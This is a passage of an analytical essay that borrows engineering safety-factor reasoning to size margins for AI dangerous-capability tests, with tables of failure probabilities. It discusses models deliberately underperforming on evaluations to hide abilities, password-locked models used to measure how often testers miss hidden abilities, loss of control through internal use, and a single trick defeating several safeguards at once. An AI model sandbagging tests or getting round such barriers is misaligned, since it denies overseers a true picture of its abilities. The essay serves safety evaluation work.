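Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) lists five things that safety factors traditionally guard against: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, imperfect theories of how structures fail, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The Eurocode's calculations leave out human error. Hansson and the Eurocode can both be right, because engineers originally adjusted factors until few buildings fell, whatever the reason. A factor calculated from probability distributions covers only the sources of error included in the calculation. Most of the Eurocode's factors also started from long experience, so they may protect against more than its formulas include.

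Hansson's argument depends on the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Suppose a shipbuilder designs a ship that seems unsinkable, and an analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson would keep the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong and it is hard to account for that possibility within the analysis itself.

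Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles into four groups. Safety factors belong to one group, safety reserves, and the other three are inherently safe design, systems that fail safely, and procedural safeguards.

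The opposing view is that people can assign a probability to anything, including the chance that their own analysis is wrong. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle handle every uncertainty. He adds that in practice engineers also rely on robustness and quality assurance.

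Hansson is right that a calculated probability should not be the only protection. But a safety factor guards against an unknown danger only if the danger acts like a larger load or a weaker material, and someone still has to choose the size of the factor. A rough probability that the analysis is wrong is useful for showing whether a larger factor would help.

### A 1 percent chance of an invalid test

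Let q be the chance that a dangerous-capability test is invalid, meaning that it gives a low score whatever the model can do. Let r be the chance that the model is over the threshold when that happens, and p the failure probability when the test is valid. Then:

P(failure) = q × r + (1 − q) × p

The table takes r as 50 percent, an invented figure, and uses the margins from the worked example.

| Chance that the test is invalid | Margin | Failure probability if the test is valid | Total failure probability |
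|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 106 | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| 1% | About 200 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 106 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

With r at 50 percent, a 1 percent chance of an invalid test (q) makes the total six times the target of 0.1 percent. Nearly doubling the margin barely reduces that total, while a check that catches nine out of ten invalid tests cuts it by three-quarters. No margin can meet the target unless q is below 0.2 percent.

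### Models that underperform on purpose

A test is invalid in this sense if the model recognises it and deliberately does badly. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model with goals of its own might do this to hide what it can do, and its developer might then choose security that is too weak. They don't estimate how often this happens. Counting known cases would give only a minimum, because it would miss the models that hid their abilities best. Open refusals, like those of Mythos 5.1 on biology tasks, are much easier to notice.

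Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might expose a hidden skill with known software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning would not work for kinds of attack that no human has discovered, because testers would have no examples to train a model on.

A developer can also measure how often its testers miss hidden abilities. One team hides abilities in a set of models, as researchers have done by locking them behind passwords, and another team tries to find them. If the testers find the hidden ability in each of 60 models, their miss rate for that kind of concealment is below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If 1 model in 10 hid a dangerous ability, q would then be at most about 0.5 percent. That is still too high for a target of 0.1 percent, and the miss rate could be higher for a model that hides an ability better than the team did.

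Delaying a public release offers little protection here. Barnett and Thiergart point out that training a misaligned model and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. The developer therefore needs to restrict the model's access to internal systems before trusting the test results.

### Threats that nobody tested

A margin on a virology test does not protect against an attack that requires no virology. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that people would miss. A model might also have parts of several skills and learn the rest from material in its prompt.

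Engineers also overlook dangers. Matousek and Schneider surveyed 800 cases of structural damage, and Frühwald and colleagues summarise the results. The people responsible had not considered the harmful influence at all in 26 percent of the cases with data on this point, and had considered it wrongly or insufficiently in another 42 percent.

A developer can estimate how many threats it has overlooked by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so its 15 are probably about half of all threats, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. The true number is larger if both teams tend to miss the same threats, which is a reason to choose outside reviewers with different training.

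Early warning tests have a related weakness. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a single cause could produce the easier skill and the dangerous one at once, and then the buffer between them would give no warning. The European Commission's chapter requires monitoring after release, which can catch some of what the tests missed, but only once people are using the model.

### Heavy tails and linked errors

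The worked example assumed that its errors were independent and normally distributed, but neither assumption is safe. If a model works in an unfamiliar way, testers may score it too low, elicit too little from it and underestimate how much others will improve it later, all for the same reason. Extreme errors may also be more common than a normal distribution allows.

The table shows the margins needed if evaluation error, the elicitation gap and later improvement have pairwise correlations of 0.5. It also shows the effect of heavy tails, modelled by giving the combined error a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

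| Assumption | Factor for a 1% target | Factor for a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and normal | 50 | 106 |
| Correlated and normal | 93 | 240 |
| Independent, with heavy tails | 67 | 1,700 |
| Correlated, with heavy tails | 134 | 8,300 |

The answers are within a factor of three of each other at 1 percent but differ by a factor of nearly 80 at 0.1 percent, and no developer has enough data to tell which row is right. Hansson describes the same problem with building materials, where two distributions can fit the test results equally well and still differ greatly in the tails.

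It is therefore more sensible to aim for a failure probability of about 1 percent with the margin and get the rest of the protection from separate barriers. If an independent barrier fails 1 time in 10, it and the margin will both fail 1 time in 1,000.

### One model with millions of users

Teichgräber notes that partial factors achieve the target reliability only on average. This is tolerable partly because buildings mostly fail one at a time. If 10,000 buildings each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in a year, about one will collapse in an average year, and five or more will collapse in the same year about once in 270 years. If 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being over a threshold unnoticed, the average number of companies affected is also one, but either none of them is affected or all 10,000 are.

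Building failures are not fully independent either. Heavy snow in the winter of 2005–2006 brought down more than 50 roofs in Germany, Austria and Poland. Hosted models also have an advantage over buildings, because a developer that finds a fault can correct every copy at once.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a limited group and watches for signs of danger, much as engineers load a bridge before opening it. The group has to be large enough to reveal rare dangers. Suppose a sign of danger appears on average once in every 100,000 months of use. A one-month trial with 10,000 users would have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and one with 300,000 users about a 95 percent chance. Even a large trial may miss attackers who wait for the full release. For downloadable weights, a staged release is useful only before publication.

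### Safeguards that fail

When a developer correctly judges a model to be above a threshold, safety depends on the developer's safeguards. Suppose 1 percent of the models it judges to be below the threshold are really above it, and its safeguards stop 95 percent of attackers on the models it judges to be above. An attacker who picks a model judged to be below the threshold has at most a 1 percent chance of getting dangerous help, compared with 5 percent for one who attacks a model with safeguards. A wider margin would reduce only the 1 percent, and it would move more models behind safeguards that fail 5 percent of the time.

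Hansson draws a similar lesson from the Titanic, which had watertight compartments but lifeboats for only about half the people on board. The lesson is that better early barriers do not justify weaker later ones. An AI developer can combine refusal training with a separate filter on answers and monitoring of accounts, and gene-synthesis companies add another barrier by screening orders. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 10 independently, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. If two of them always fail together because the same trick defeats both, all three fail 1 time in 100. Testers should therefore attack the barriers together as well as separately. A thief who steals the weights can avoid every barrier the developer runs, so security against theft needs its own assessment.

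### Developers who choose their own factors

Frühwald and colleagues cite the engineer Kaminetsky, who divided human errors into ignorance, carelessness and greed. Training helps only with ignorance. In an AI company, commercial pressure can affect a margin without anyone falsifying a result, because so many of its inputs are matters of judgement.

Suppose a developer reduces all four standard deviations in the worked example by a fifth, the typical elicitation gap from a factor of 2 to 1.5, and the typical later improvement from a factor of 2.5 to 1.8. Each change would be easy to defend. Together they reduce the margin for a target failure probability of 1 percent from a factor of 50 to 17. If the original inputs were right, the failure probability with the smaller margin is about 10 percent.

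A developer can limit this by publishing its inputs before it tests the model and by having an outside organisation check them, as Annex B recommends for a grandstand. Ren and colleagues also advise examining the conditions that led to a mistake, such as too small a budget for checking, as well as the person who made it. For an AI company, those conditions include how much time testers have before a planned release and whether they can delay it.

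Outside review needs capable reviewers and people willing to speak to them. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also called for a dedicated whistleblower channel because they saw a gap in the existing legal protections.

### The cost of too much margin

Extra safeguards on a model can block a vaccine researcher along with an attacker, whereas extra steel costs money but rarely makes a building less useful. Companies that sign the EU Code recognise that it is valuable to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and that this precision takes more technical effort. Giving verified researchers wider access is one way to reduce the harm to legitimate work.

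People may also stop taking a threshold seriously if it triggers too early. With the worked example's margin of 106 and ninefold growth a year, the developer would have to apply safeguards about 17 months before it expects users to reach the threshold. A company that releases four models a year would safeguard about five models in a row that probably did not need it. Its staff might then start to treat the requirement as a formality, or press for a higher threshold.

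Graded responses reduce this problem. When a model first comes within the margin, the developer could commission harder tests and an outside review, and limit the release to a smaller group. It would then apply the full safeguards unless the new evidence showed that the model was far enough below the threshold. The full safeguards are more demanding, but they can wait for better evidence as long as the model stays restricted.
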